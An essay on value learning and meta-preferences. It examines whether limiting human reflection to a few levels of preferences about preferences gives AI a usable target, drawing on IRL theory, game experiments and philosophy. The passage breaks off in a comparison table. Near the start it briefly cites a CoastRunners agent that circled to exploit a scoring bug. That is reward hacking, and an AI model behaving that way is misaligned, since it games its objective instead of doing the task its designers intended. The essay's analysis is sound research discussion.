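# Are human preferences about preferences, taken to a limited depth of reflection, a suitable target for value learning?

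## What are meta-preferences, and why must a value learner deal with them?

Value learning is an approach to AI safety in which an AI system infers what people value from evidence such as their behaviour, statements and judgements, so that nobody has to write the values in by hand. Hand-written values can go wrong even in small cases. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions a trained system that never finished the course in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, because it had found a bug that let it run up a high score by crashing round in circles.

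Inferring a person's values is hard when they wish they had different preferences. Suppose a man watches random online videos until midnight most nights but wishes he didn't want to. An AI system that goes by his behavior would conclude that he loves the videos and that it should find him better ones, while one that goes by his wish would conclude that the videos are a habit it should help him break.

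His wish is a meta-preference, which is a preference about his own preferences or about how others should interpret and combine them. He could also have a view about that wish, and a view about that view, and in principle the series never ends. One way to end it is to say that people only ever reflect to a few levels, and to have the AI system learn exactly those. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, raised this option in 2020 and immediately set it aside.

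### Levels

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "A prefers X to Y". Suppose a man prefers an evening of videos to an evening with a book. This is a level 0 preference, because it is about the world. At level 1, he would prefer to be someone who picks the book. At level 2, he might decide that this wish is puritanism he got from his parents and that he would be better off without it.

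This report counts levels from zero, so what philosophers call a "second-order desire" is level 1 here. The term comes from Harry Frankfurt, who defined it in 1971 as a desire to have a first-order desire. Course notes from Pomona College set out this definition and his definition of a second-order volition, which is the wish that a particular desire should move one to act. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who wants to feel his addicted patients' cravings but does not want to take the drug.

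Value learning needs a broader notion than Frankfurt's, because people also care about how their preferences fit together. In *Conditional meta-preferences*, Stuart Armstrong gives the example "I'd want my preferences to be more consistent" and notes that many such attitudes depend on the facts. For example, a person may want to give up a cause if acting on it leads to disasters.

Armstrong's *Learning (meta-)preferences* gives an everyday example of level 2. It starts from a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie over blueberry and then switches to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry. Most people would rather not choose like that. They have a level 1 preference that the options they don't take should not affect the one they do. But when offered cake, many of them will take the second-largest piece so as not to look greedy, and which piece that is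 depends on the pieces they leave. This level 0 choice breaks the level 1 rule, and on reflection people side with the choice, which is a level 2 judgment.

Meta-preferences are harder to define than these examples suggest. In a short talk, *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner considers a smoker who wants to quit. Wanting to quit could mean that he would swallow a pill that stopped him smoking, that he has certain feelings about smoking and talks about it in certain ways, or that, given access to the code of a powerful AI system, he would edit it so that smoking did not count among his real preferences. Steiner finds a shared pattern in these but no shared essence, and he treats meta-preferences as a subset of preferences. If that is right, a system has to detect them from what people do and say, just as it detects a taste for videos.

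### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

The standard technique here is inverse reinforcement learning. The system watches someone act and works back to a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation, such that the behaviour makes sense as an attempt to score well. To do this it needs an assumption about how people get from what they want to what they do. Perfect rationality is too strong, so researchers usually allow for noise. In the most common version, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise, the probability of a choice *c* grows with its expected utility:

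P(*c*) ∝ exp(β · E[U(*c*)])

The parameter β stands for how rational the person is. At zero he picks at random, and as β grows he comes closer to always picking the best option.

Suppose the man watches videos on nine evenings out of ten and reads on the tenth. With β set to 1, odds of nine to one mean that U(videos) exceeds U(book) by ln 9, or about 2.2. On this model, he clearly prefers the videos and picked the book by mistake. He says that the evening with the book was the only one that went right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the designers of many recommender systems make the same assumption, that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one he finds most rewarding. The noise model doesn't fit this man because he acts against his own wishes systematically, not at random, so more nights of data would only make the system surer of the wrong answer.

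If β is −1 instead, the man tends to choose what is worse for him. The same ten evenings then imply that the book is better for him than the videos by 2.2, and the model fits his choices exactly as well. Modellers exclude negative values of β before they look at any data.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this is a general problem. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions, with all the person's biases and lapses. The result is *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the person's policy, meaning what they do in every possible situation. Even an observer who knows π perfectly cannot recover *R* from it alone, because for any reward function there is a planner that yields π. One such planner ignores its input and always outputs π. Armstrong and Mindermann also draw on earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show what this means for an AI system.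 Whatever the system does, its regret (the value lost compared with the best course) is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits the evidence.

One rival explanation is especially awkward because it reverses the person's preferences. Define the planner −*p* as the one that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π, because the two minus signs cancel. If *p* is fully rational, the pair (*p*, *R*) describes an agent who pursues *R* perfectly, while (−*p*, −*R*) describes one who wants the exact opposite and always does the worst thing for himself. Both act the same way in every situation. An AI system that settled on the second description would try to give the person everything he avoids.

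Scientists meet this kind of trouble all the time, and the usual remedy is to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise simplicity as Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. The flipped pair costs only a few symbols more than the original, the price of two minus signs, so simplicity hardly separates them. Worse, some absurd pairs are about as short as any pair can be. One describes an agent who wants nothing at all and carries out π by rote. Another describes an agent whose only desire is to do whatever π prescribes. Each takes barely more code than π itself. (A contrived programming language could reverse the ranking, as they admit, so the result holds only for languages that express a few basic operations briefly.)

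They also argue that the pair a sensible human judge would pick is much longer than these, because it has to include so much detail about human error. For instance, it would have to specify why anchoring, the effect of an irrelevant number on what people will pay, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This is a conjecture, and I think it is the weakest part of the paper, because a description can be very long and still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour.

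The sign flip does not depend on the conjecture, because even if the sensible pair were the shortest, flipping its signs would make it only a few symbols longer.

None of this matters for predicting the man, since every pair predicts the same evenings, but it does matter once a system acts on *R*. Armstrong makes this distinction in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, where he says that people attribute preferences in this sense in order to satisfy them, and that a description that is good for prediction may not be good for satisfying them.

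Looking inside the person instead would not be enough by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers. In this hand the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. Someone who could read the procedure in her head could tell which one she had only if they already knew what its parts stood for, because the variables in a brain are not labelled.

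So a value learner also needs an assumption that doesn't come from its observations. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, a belief about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They compare the situation to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. People evidently share such assumptions, since they routinely judge one another's motives and lapses and often agree.

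Later work still needs a model of how a person chooses. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts the unknowns for a person who chooses noisily but sensibly. With |S| situations and |A| actions, there are |S| × |A| rewards to find, but the choice probabilities supply only |S| × (|A| − 1) independent numbers. For ten situations and four actions, that means finding forty rewards from thirty numbers. Researchers make up the difference by adding restrictions. If those are wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, even where the model fits the behaviour perfectly, and only some predictions about new situations remain correct. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes the assumption that the person's way of choosing stays fixed over time, but it still needs some model of how the person chooses.

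### The regress

The person himself is the obvious source for the missing assumption. The man with the videos has already said which of his impulses he regards as a mistake. *Learning (meta-)preferences* builds on this idea by counting a tendency as a bias only if the person, at some level, endorses calling it one. A value learner has to deal with meta-preferences mainly because they bear directly on which tendencies are biases, a question that behaviour leaves open. A learner that ignores them in effect takes the man's behaviour on the nine evenings at face value.

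But a statement about one's own preferences is an action like any other, and a value learner has to interpret it. When the man says he would rather read, he may mean it, but he may also be embarrassed in front of whoever asked. People's judgments of their own values are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which these judgments changed with the order of the questions, and they conclude that one cannot "simply" adopt a person's view of his own rationality.

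Steiner (2020) describes the general difficulty in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*. A person's values exist only as parts of some model of him, and many models are possible. Our man could be modelled as a lover of videos or as a reader with a bad habit. Steiner's answer is that the right model is "the one humans think is best". But what the man thinks best is itself a preference, so the system must infer it from a model of him as someone with preferences about models. There are several of those models too, and he may have views on which of them is right.

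Steiner had some hope that the series of preferences about preferences might converge, because people handle something similar whenever they communicate. A driver who flashes his headlights to tell another driver to check hers expects her to work out why he did it. He is therefore modelling her model of him, and so on through about four layers. Communication doesn't require dozens of layers, and each layer can leave out most of the detail of the one inside it, so a crude innermost model does little harm. With values, however, each new level needs a larger model that contains the previous one, since a model of the person who judges a preference has to include the person who holds it. Steiner worried that this recursion "explodes rather than converging". He also doubted that people could contribute much at the higher levels, since they cannot hold a whole model of themselves in mind and form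 definite opinions about it.

### Three responses

Steiner's post on communication and his follow-up from later in 2020 together give three ways of dealing with this. One is to deny that the series is infinite. On this view, people compute a finite number of levels, so the system should model those levels and reproduce them faithfully. This is the simplest form of bounded depth, in which preferences count up to some level and there is nothing to learn above it.

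Another approach is to look for a fixed point, a model of the person that meets its own standards and preferably still gives roughly the same verdicts as people do in easy cases. Steiner calls this the generator view, because each level produces the level below it. One mind computes all the levels, so a single model of that mind that meets its own standards can stand in for all of them.

Steiner preferred to treat the higher levels as corrections to level 0 that shrink quickly, which he called the patch view. A system of this kind also stops after a few levels, so it is easy to confuse with bounded depth. But it stops because further levels, which may well exist, would change the answer too little to matter. Bounded depth relies instead on the claim that people do not go any further, and it does not require the corrections to be small.

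Steiner dismissed bounded depth in half a sentence, on the grounds that it implies value learning should aim for perfect imitation of humans, a conclusion he considered absurd. He did not explain why it would imply this, but the argument is presumably as follows. Suppose the man's reflection has only three levels. His judgements at the top level then settle everything beneath them, even if he makes them when he is tired or has misunderstood the question. No higher level exists from which any of them could count as a mistake, so a system misses its target whenever it departs from what he would say, and it can succeed only by copying him. Armstrong and Mindermann list the usual reasons for learning a reward function instead of copying behaviour: the system may have to outperform people, work in environments they have never encountered, or be open to inspection. A perfect copy of the man would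 fail to meet at least the first of these requirements.

The step has a gap, because a person can want others to correct his mistakes, and a system that learned this preference would have some reason not to repeat them. Whether that is enough to justify limiting the depth of reflection depends partly on facts about people, such as how many levels they compute and how stable their answers are at each level. It also depends on whether a judgement has any special authority because the person happened to stop reflecting at that point, and no experiment on human reflection could establish that.

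## How many levels of reflection do people carry out?

Limiting the depth of reflection means choosing a number of levels, so we need to know how many levels people carry out. Steiner's comparison with communication suggests that the number is small.

The four layers in his example of one driver flashing his headlights at another are:

1. He thinks her lights need checking, so he flashes his.
2. She knows that this is why he is flashing.
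3. He knows that she will read the flash this way.
4. She knows that he is flashing because he expects her to read it this way.

With layer 1 alone, Steiner notes, people could treat one another only as machines that respond to stimuli.

Linguistic communication seems to need about four layers too. In *Understanding verbal understanding*, Sperber (1994) held that a competent speaker must be able to form at least third-order intentions, and a competent hearer must be able to attribute at least fourth-order ones. He added that neither needs to be conscious of this complexity. So people may carry out levels that they would never report, and a system could not find the number just by asking them.

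Steiner quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett on how far people can go when they try. Dennett wrote that there is no limit in principle, but that most people can keep track of "only about five or six orders, under the best of circumstances". He made the point in a sentence with about ten verbs such as "suspect", "wonder" and "realize". Few readers will finish it still sure who thinks what about whom, so it demonstrates well that there is a practical limit. The figure of five or six is only his impression, though, and it comes from a paper about communication among monkeys.

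### Counting steps in a guessing game

Economists have tried to measure something similar with a game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. A player who thinks the others pick at random expects an average of 50 and guesses 33. If he thinks the others will all guess 33, he guesses 22, and if he thinks they will all guess 22, he guesses 15. Repeating this reasoning indefinitely leads to zero, the only number that equals two thirds of itself. When people first play the game, the group's average is usually between 20 and 35.

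Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, turned such results into a count. In their model, players who take zero steps choose at random. A player who takes *k* steps believes that everyone else takes fewer than he does. He is right about the relative numbers of these shallower players, and he picks the best reply to them. The share of players who take *k* steps follows a Poisson distribution:

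f(*k*) = e^(−τ) · τ^*k* / *k*!

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ, the average number of steps, by finding the value that best fit people's choices. Across 60 estimates from several other types of game, the median was 1.55, and half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. The researchers suggested 1.5 as a reasonable value for predicting behavior in new games. At that value, the formula puts 22% of players at zero steps, 33% at one, 25% at two, 13% at three and about 7% at four or more.

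The model also gives a reason for stopping. With τ at 1.5, a player who takes one step guesses 33.3. A player who takes two steps thinks that 40% of the others choose at random and 60% take one step, so he expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7. A player who takes three steps guesses 23.9, and one who takes four guesses 22.8. Each extra step changes the guess by less (6.7, then 2.8, then 1.1), so a player who stops at three loses very little. Camerer and colleagues point out more generally that someone who already takes many steps gains nothing by taking one more.

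This fits Steiner's patch view better than bounded depth, since the further steps exist but hardly change the answer. But the changes shrink here because of how the game works, and they may not shrink for preferences. If the man with the videos decides that his wish to read is only his parents' puritanism, his level 2 judgement cancels the whole level 1 correction, and he goes back to watching the videos.

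The guesses also don't show how far people are able to reason. When game theorists played, their most common guess was zero, which is where the full argument leads, but their average was 19, so the best guess was about 13. A player who follows the argument to the end but guesses 13 because he doubts that the others have done so looks like someone who stopped early. In *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions*, Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona (2017) tested whether people hold such beliefs about other players by having one group play games and another predict what the players had done. The predictors often expected a handful of naive players and others who would exploit them, so a shallow move can come from a low opinion of the other players' reasoning.

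The game theorists who guessed zero also can't have got there one step at a time, because repeatedly taking a third off a number never reduces it to zero. They must have seen the pattern and gone straight to zero, the number that another step leaves unchanged. Proponents of the generator view hope for a similar jump from an endless series to a fixed point, and people's limited patience for single steps doesn't rule it out.

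### From other minds to one's own preferences

The step counts can't simply carry over to levels of preference, because tracking what other people think differs from judging one's own preferences. Someone who can follow five orders of "he thinks that she thinks" may have no opinion about whether he ought to want what he wants to want, while the man who blames his parents for his guilt about videos has reached level 2 without any complicated nesting. Games also have a winning number, so players can find out whether they reasoned well, but the man has no comparable way to check whether he was right about his parents.

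Some economics experiments come closer. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, which rules they wanted their choices to follow, and later showed them where they had broken those rules. Every decision could affect what the participants earned.

Nielsen and Rehbeck first looked at six standard rules of rational choice. One of them, which Sidney Morgenbesser broke in the joke about the pies, is that an option one doesn't take should make no difference to one's choice. For each rule, participants chose whether to have the experimenters apply it on their behalf or to make the choice themselves. Wanting one's choices to follow a rule is a level 1 preference. To catch people who would agree to anything, they also included the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". About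 85% of participants wanted the genuine rules and about 10% wanted the opposites.

Next, the participants made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to tempt people to break the rules. People who had asked for a rule were no less likely to break it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

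Finally, each participant saw the rules they had asked for next to the choices that broke them. They could change the choice, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. In effect this is a level 2 question, because it asks whether a choice or a preference about one's choices should give way. Of 468 conflicts, participants resolved 47% by changing the choice and 13% by dropping the rule, and they left 37% standing. The total hides large differences between rules:

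| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choice | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice when the same pair comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore options you don't take | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a part that both lotteries share, whatever it is | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
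| Keep your preference when a third lottery is mixed into both | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Take the lottery with the better odds of beating any given amount | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

In the remaining cases, people did both, or changed their choices but still broke the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck explained the rules in the last three rows by mixing lotteries together, which makes these rules harder to follow. Nielsen and Rehbeck could not say whether people rejected these rules on reflection or failed to see why their choices broke them.

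Some participants had asked for both a rule and its opposite, and they also got a chance to reconsider, which meant choosing between two level 1 preferences. About 70% dropped exactly one of the two rules, and nearly nine in ten of those dropped the absurd one. So people can make sensible judgements at level 2, at least when someone asks them a simple question.

### How firm are these judgements?

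The finding that people side with their rules over their choices has held up better for some of the six rules than for others. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the original data to test whether people changed their choices to fit a sensible rule more often than to fit its opposite. This is the right comparison, because someone who would change his choices to fit any rule he had selected reveals little about his values by doing so. The reanalysis found a clear difference for only two rules, the one about options not taken and the one about A, B and C. For the rule about choosing the same way twice, so few people had selected the opposite that the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

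Nielsen and Rehbeck's own online experiment, with 500 people, suggests the same thing. It covered only the rule about mixing in a third lottery. Participants changed their lottery choices in 31% of conflicts with that rule and in 31% of conflicts with its opposite.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the rule about options not taken, where the original result had looked strong. On average, people who had broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations, still more than the 7% for people who had asked for the opposite rule and broken that. But in the original laboratory data, the figure for the genuine rule, calculated in the same way, was 71%. The level 1 preferences were also much less clear than before. 78% of participants asked for the rule and 51% asked for its opposite, so at least 29% must have asked for both, even though they contradict each other.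 Online participants pay less attention than students in a laboratory, which probably explains part of this. A value learner that gathers judgements from large numbers of people would face the same problem.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the set-up and got nearly the reverse of the original result. They left out the absurd opposites, which they suspected had made the standard rules look better than they were. They also called the rules "choice assistants" and chose lotteries for which a person might have a good reason to break a rule.

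In one pair, the first lottery had a 20% chance of paying €30, a 42% chance of paying €9 and a 38% chance of paying nothing. The second had the same chance of paying €30, but a 38% chance of paying €9 and a 42% chance of paying nothing. The second was slightly worse, so under the last rule in the table, a person should take the first. However, a single random number decided both lotteries, and in a fifth of cases the first paid nothing while the second paid €30. A person who would hate to see that happen has a reason to take the second.

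The 237 participants in the main experiment were less keen on the rules than the students in Ohio. On average, 61% wanted a given rule, ranging from 40% to 83%. Herweg and colleagues classified violations after participants could revise everything. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and did not want it. Of the violations that fit either description, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes.

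Unlike Nielsen and Rehbeck, Herweg and colleagues included people who had never wanted the rule in their percentages, and someone who breaks a rule he never wanted has no conflict between levels to resolve. But this difference in method can't explain why far fewer people wanted some of the rules in the first place. Herweg and colleagues describe experiments by Humphrey and Kruse in which many participants also stood by their choices, even after being given specific arguments against them.

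Rules for choosing lotteries are also a rather weak example of meta-preferences, since few people have struggled for years to follow one like the rule about A, B and C. Steiner's smoker who wants to quit has much more at stake and has probably faced the conflict every day. It isn't clear whether that makes his level 1 wish firmer than a student's liking for a rule, or only makes him more used to ignoring it.

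### Does the depth stay the same?

A limited depth of reflection gives value learning a definite target only if the number of levels people carry out is reasonably stable. Evidence from games suggests that the number varies with both the player and the task. Camerer and colleagues estimated an average of about 1 step of reasoning for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of eighty-year-olds, 2.8 for portfolio managers, 3 for Caltech students and 3.7 for game theorists. In games where players must work out what another player's signal reveals, the researchers' unpublished estimates fell below 1, perhaps because this kind of reasoning uses more working memory.

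Effort matters too. In one version of the guessing game, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 per person per round roughly doubled the estimated number of steps, although only fourteen people played for the higher amount. Tiredness seems to work in the other direction. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a version of their experiment in which turning down a rule cost $1, so people asked for more rules and ran into more conflicts. They left 33% of conflicts standing at the first opportunity to revise and 65% at the last. (In the main experiment the rise was from 31% to 40%, which may be chance.)

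Camerer and colleagues mention in a footnote that when experimenters ask players to state what they think the others will do, the number of steps sometimes goes up. This is the most awkward finding for bounded depth because, if reflection on preferences works in a similar way, asking about a level can create a judgement at that level. The man with the videos may never have considered whether he stands by his wish to read. Once a system asks him, he has to think about it, and he forms a level 2 judgement he didn't have before. The system's designers could then prompt a level 3 judgement in the same way.

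Before a system could use the number of levels that people carry out, somebody would therefore have to decide whose reflection counts, on which subjects, after how much sleep and in answer to which questions. There may well be a hard ceiling around Dennett's five or six levels, but it would do little to define the target, because people usually stop well below it. Counting only unprompted reflection would give the target a definite meaning, but it would exclude judgements that people might readily make if asked.

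It is harder to say whether judgements get less reliable at higher levels, because none of these experiments asked the same people the same kind of question at successive levels. Judgements were often unreliable even at the lowest level. Of the students who wanted to make the same choice whenever the same pair came up, 46% failed to do so at least once in two tests. At level 1, some online participants asked for both a rule and its opposite. At level 2, over a third of the conflicts in Ohio stayed unresolved.

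Reflecting at a higher level did not filter these errors out, and siding with the higher-level preference may not be a sign of careful thought. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave their online participants a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. People who scored below average changed their choices to fit the rule in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. For those who scored above average, the figures were closer, at 27% and 30%. People who changed their choices also began to respond sooner, after 28 seconds compared with 41 for those who dropped the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck mention that a quick response can indicate a strong preference, but it could also come from people who deferred to the rule without thinking much about it.

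## Is there a principled level at which to stop?

Even if a value learner knew how many levels of reflection people carry out, it would still need a reason to let the last judgement before they stop settle what a person values. Philosophers have argued since 1971 about whether there is such a reason. That year, Harry Frankfurt used desires about desires to explain what a person is, and then had to explain why the series of higher-level desires doesn't go on forever.

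### Frankfurt's decisive commitment

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to their desire for the drug. One of them hates being an addict. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants his desire to refrain to be the one that moves him. This last want is a second-order volition, at level 1. By forming it he sides with his desire to refrain, so he can meaningfully say that he takes the drug against his will, even though the desire that moves him is his own. The other addict may also have both desires, but he doesn't care which one moves him. Frankfurt calls him a wanton and doesn't count him as a person, even if he reasons well about how to get the drug.

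Level 1 desires can conflict as well, and someone torn between them may look for a level 2 desire to break the tie. Frankfurt saw no theoretical limit to the number of levels. He thought only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from refusing to side with any desire until they have formed a higher one. He also thought that someone who kept refusing would be on the way to destroying himself as a person.

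If people stopped reflecting only because they were tired, the level at which they stopped would have no authority. But Frankfurt believed that a person can also end the series of higher-order desires without doing so arbitrarily. His example is a man who wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he wants to want that, the man can properly answer that the question does not arise, because his commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. Frankfurt thought it hardly mattered whether one describes this as an endless series of confirming desires or as a decision that makes questions about higher levels pointless.

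On either description, a value learner could stop at level 1 and lose nothing, since the levels above it either agree with it or don't exist. This supports a bounded depth only for people who have made up their minds. The man with the videos, who suspects that his wish to read is only his parents' puritanism, has reached level 2 without committing himself to anything. Another man might settle the same question permanently at level 1. Frankfurt's stopping point depends on how firmly someone is committed to a desire, so it doesn't imply any particular number of levels.

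### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson asked whether someone could be a wanton about his higher-order desires. Suppose two of a person's desires conflict, and he has a desire of order *n* in favour of the first but none above order *n* − 1 in favour of the second. For Frankfurt, this makes the first more truly his own. Watson replied that the desire of order *n* is still only a desire, so it adds to the number of competing desires without giving any of them special standing. The person may not care whether it wins, and the same can happen at every higher level.

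Watson thought that appealing to a decisive commitment did not help. If the commitment is only a refusal to go to a higher level, it is arbitrary. If it is more than that, the levels are unnecessary, because people can commit themselves directly to a course of action, at level 0.

He thought people generally ask which action is most worth doing, and seldom start by asking which of their desires they would like to act on. When the man with the videos reaches the level 0 judgement that reading makes for a better evening, he has a reason to read, and as a by-product the same reason leads him to the level 1 wish that his desire to read should win.

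So Watson sorted wants by their source. People want some things because they judge them good, and others because of appetite, passion or upbringing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in it. Someone who grew up believing that divorce is always wrong may still be averse to it after he stops seeing any justification for staying married. Watson counted such attitudes from upbringing as nonrational, like appetites, although people often express them in the language of values and feel guilty for acting against them.

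That description may fit the man with the videos. If his wish to read is only a leftover from his parents, it is poorer evidence of what he values than his liking for videos, even though it is one level higher. A target that ranks higher-level preferences above lower ones would then be wrong about what he values.

Watson still needed a way to pick out which judgements count as someone's values. He chose the principles and ends that a person would describe as defining a good life "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment". He added this restriction because a desire can affect a person's judgement while it lasts, so that he thinks a thing worthwhile only while he craves it. But this replaces the levels with conditions on the moment of judgement, and one can ask why those conditions should have authority, just as Watson asked about the levels. His partial answer is that nobody can reject all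 his values at once, because he needs some of them to reject the others. This explains why everybody must have some standpoint. As Watson admitted, it doesn't guarantee that a person has only one, or that his standpoint settles every question.

### Frankfurt's later replies

Frankfurt returned to the problem in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), where he compared a decisive commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of numbers may add it up again to be sure, and he could go on checking forever. He might stop because he is bored, but if he stops because he is confident that further checks would give the same result, his stopping isn't arbitrary. Frankfurt argued that, in the same way, a commitment is decisive if the person makes it believing that no further accurate inquiry would require him to change his mind.

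A sum has a right answer whether or not anybody checks it, but it isn't obvious what the man with the videos would check his wish against. The most natural answer is his own further reflection. He may then stop at level 1 if levels 2, 3 and 4 would not change his verdict. That is a good reason to stop, but it rests on a prediction that could be false. It also belongs to Steiner's patch view, on which the higher levels exist but change little. It doesn't justify a learner in stopping at level 1 when level 2 would overturn the result.

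By 1992, in *The Faintest Passion*, Frankfurt was relying on satisfaction instead. A person identifies with a desire if he is satisfied with having it, and satisfaction is the absence of any urge to change things, not a further desire or judgement. This ends the regress, because an absence needs no higher desire to confirm it. But someone who is drugged or worn down may also feel no urge to change things. To exclude him, one would have to require that the person be satisfied while sober and well informed, which again puts conditions on the judge.

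Frankfurt (2005) described reason and love as the sources of people's decisive motivations and of strict constraints on what they do. This suggests a firmer place to stop, at what a person cannot help caring about. A mother who cares about her child in this way gains little from asking whether she wants to care. But few people feel that way about online videos, and a value learner has to deal with ordinary preferences as well as love.

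### Lewis's second-order desires

David Lewis's *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989) contains an unusually exact attempt to tie value to one level. Lewis starts from the schema that something is a value if and only if we would tend to value it under ideal conditions. The schema leaves open, among other things, what valuing is, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Lewis holds that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that the ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To find out whether an evening with a book is a value, one pictures it as completely as one can and sees whether one wants to want it.

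Lewis used the example of an addict to show that desiring something isn't enough for valuing it. The addict desires his high but hates himself for desiring it, so it would be odd to say that he values it. He values instead the ordinary state of mind that he wishes he desired.

The example gives a good reason to leave level 0, but the same kind of example can be built a level higher. The man who blames his wish to read on his parents desires to desire the book, and he would like to be free of that second-order desire just as the addict would like to be free of his craving. If the addict's attitude shows that he doesn't value his high, then this man's attitude seems to show that he doesn't value reading. The obvious case for stopping at level 1 is economy, since it is the lowest level at which desiring and valuing differ, and nobody needs level 2 to describe the addict. But economy can't explain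 why the argument should work only once.

Lewis could say that imagination corrects the mistake, so no further level is necessary. If the man fully pictured his evenings with a book, including the dull chapters, he might no longer wish to want them. That may well happen, but it isn't guaranteed, because picturing what reading is like doesn't show him where his wish came from. He could imagine every page and still want, out of guilt, to be a reader.

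People may also differ in what they desire to desire, however vividly they imagine it. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this failure to converge a recurring problem for dispositional theories of value, because they define value by how "we" respond.

### Adding levels and improving the judge

Lewis's theory combines two ways of correcting a person that are easy to confuse. One is to ask about a higher level, and the other is to ask under better conditions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives examples that separate them in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021):

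- Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is really a simple robot with no consciousness. If he knew this, he would stop caring about it in the same way. He needs a fact, and he doesn't have to reflect on his desires at all.
- Harriet feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to suffer, and she wishes she didn't. She may know all the relevant facts already, and the correction comes from level 1.
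- Denny knows that $10,000 would probably save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity, and he is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give the money away. He needs neither a new fact nor a higher level.

We can write J(*n*, *c*) for the judgement a person would make at level *n* under conditions *c*. Adding levels raises *n*, while idealising the judge changes *c*. A person can reflect to level 5 while drunk and misinformed, and a calm expert can judge at level 0 without thinking about his own preferences.

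Bounded depth sets the level of reflection, *n*, but not the conditions under which people make judgements. People always judge under some conditions, so a system that learns what they would say at level 2 must also learn when they would say it. Taking people as they are doesn't avoid the choice of conditions, because the man with the videos may give different answers at midnight and at breakfast, and he is equally himself at both times.

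### Advisers who know everything

Philosophers who idealise the judge often imagine a better-informed version of the person as his adviser. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, quoted by Murphy (1999), a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his situation with full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances, and without errors of thought or instrumental rationality. Murphy compares this with the theories of Henry Sidgwick, who also required full information, and Richard Brandt, who required only knowledge of established facts. Of the three, only Railton uses a second-order desire.

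In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear liquids.

These theories use a second-order desire because the adviser isn't in the position of the person he advises. Someone who knows everything has no wish to look anything up, but Lonnie may still have reason to consult a doctor. Michael Smith later made the same point with Watson's squash player. A fully rational loser would walk over and shake his opponent's hand, but the actual loser would hit his opponent if he got that close. His rational self would therefore advise him to stay away. The extra level lets the adviser take account of the person's weaknesses, and it has nothing to do with how far the person reflects.

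Smith's paper, from the same 1989 symposium as Lewis's, idealises the person's reasoning. On his analysis, an act is right if the agent would desire to do it after deliberating according to the principles of reason that correspond to moral principles. One such principle might be that if an act would relieve someone's pain, that counts in favour of doing it. If principles like this are valid, everyone who reasons by them will end up with the same desires about what is right. Deliberation would then have a natural end that didn't depend on counting levels.

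Smith accepted that there may be no such principles. In that case, either all judgements of rightness are false, or people must revise their idea of what rightness is. He also quoted Lewis, who thought that classifying a disposition to value the right things as part of rationality was only juggling with terms. A value learner that relied on Smith's theory couldn't learn the principles by counting how often people follow them, so it would need another source.

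Each of these theories makes a choice about levels and a choice about conditions:

| Theory | Level that counts | Conditions of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 1971 | Level 1, or higher if the person is still torn | None, as long as the commitment is decisive |
| Watson | Level 0 | A cool moment without self-deception |
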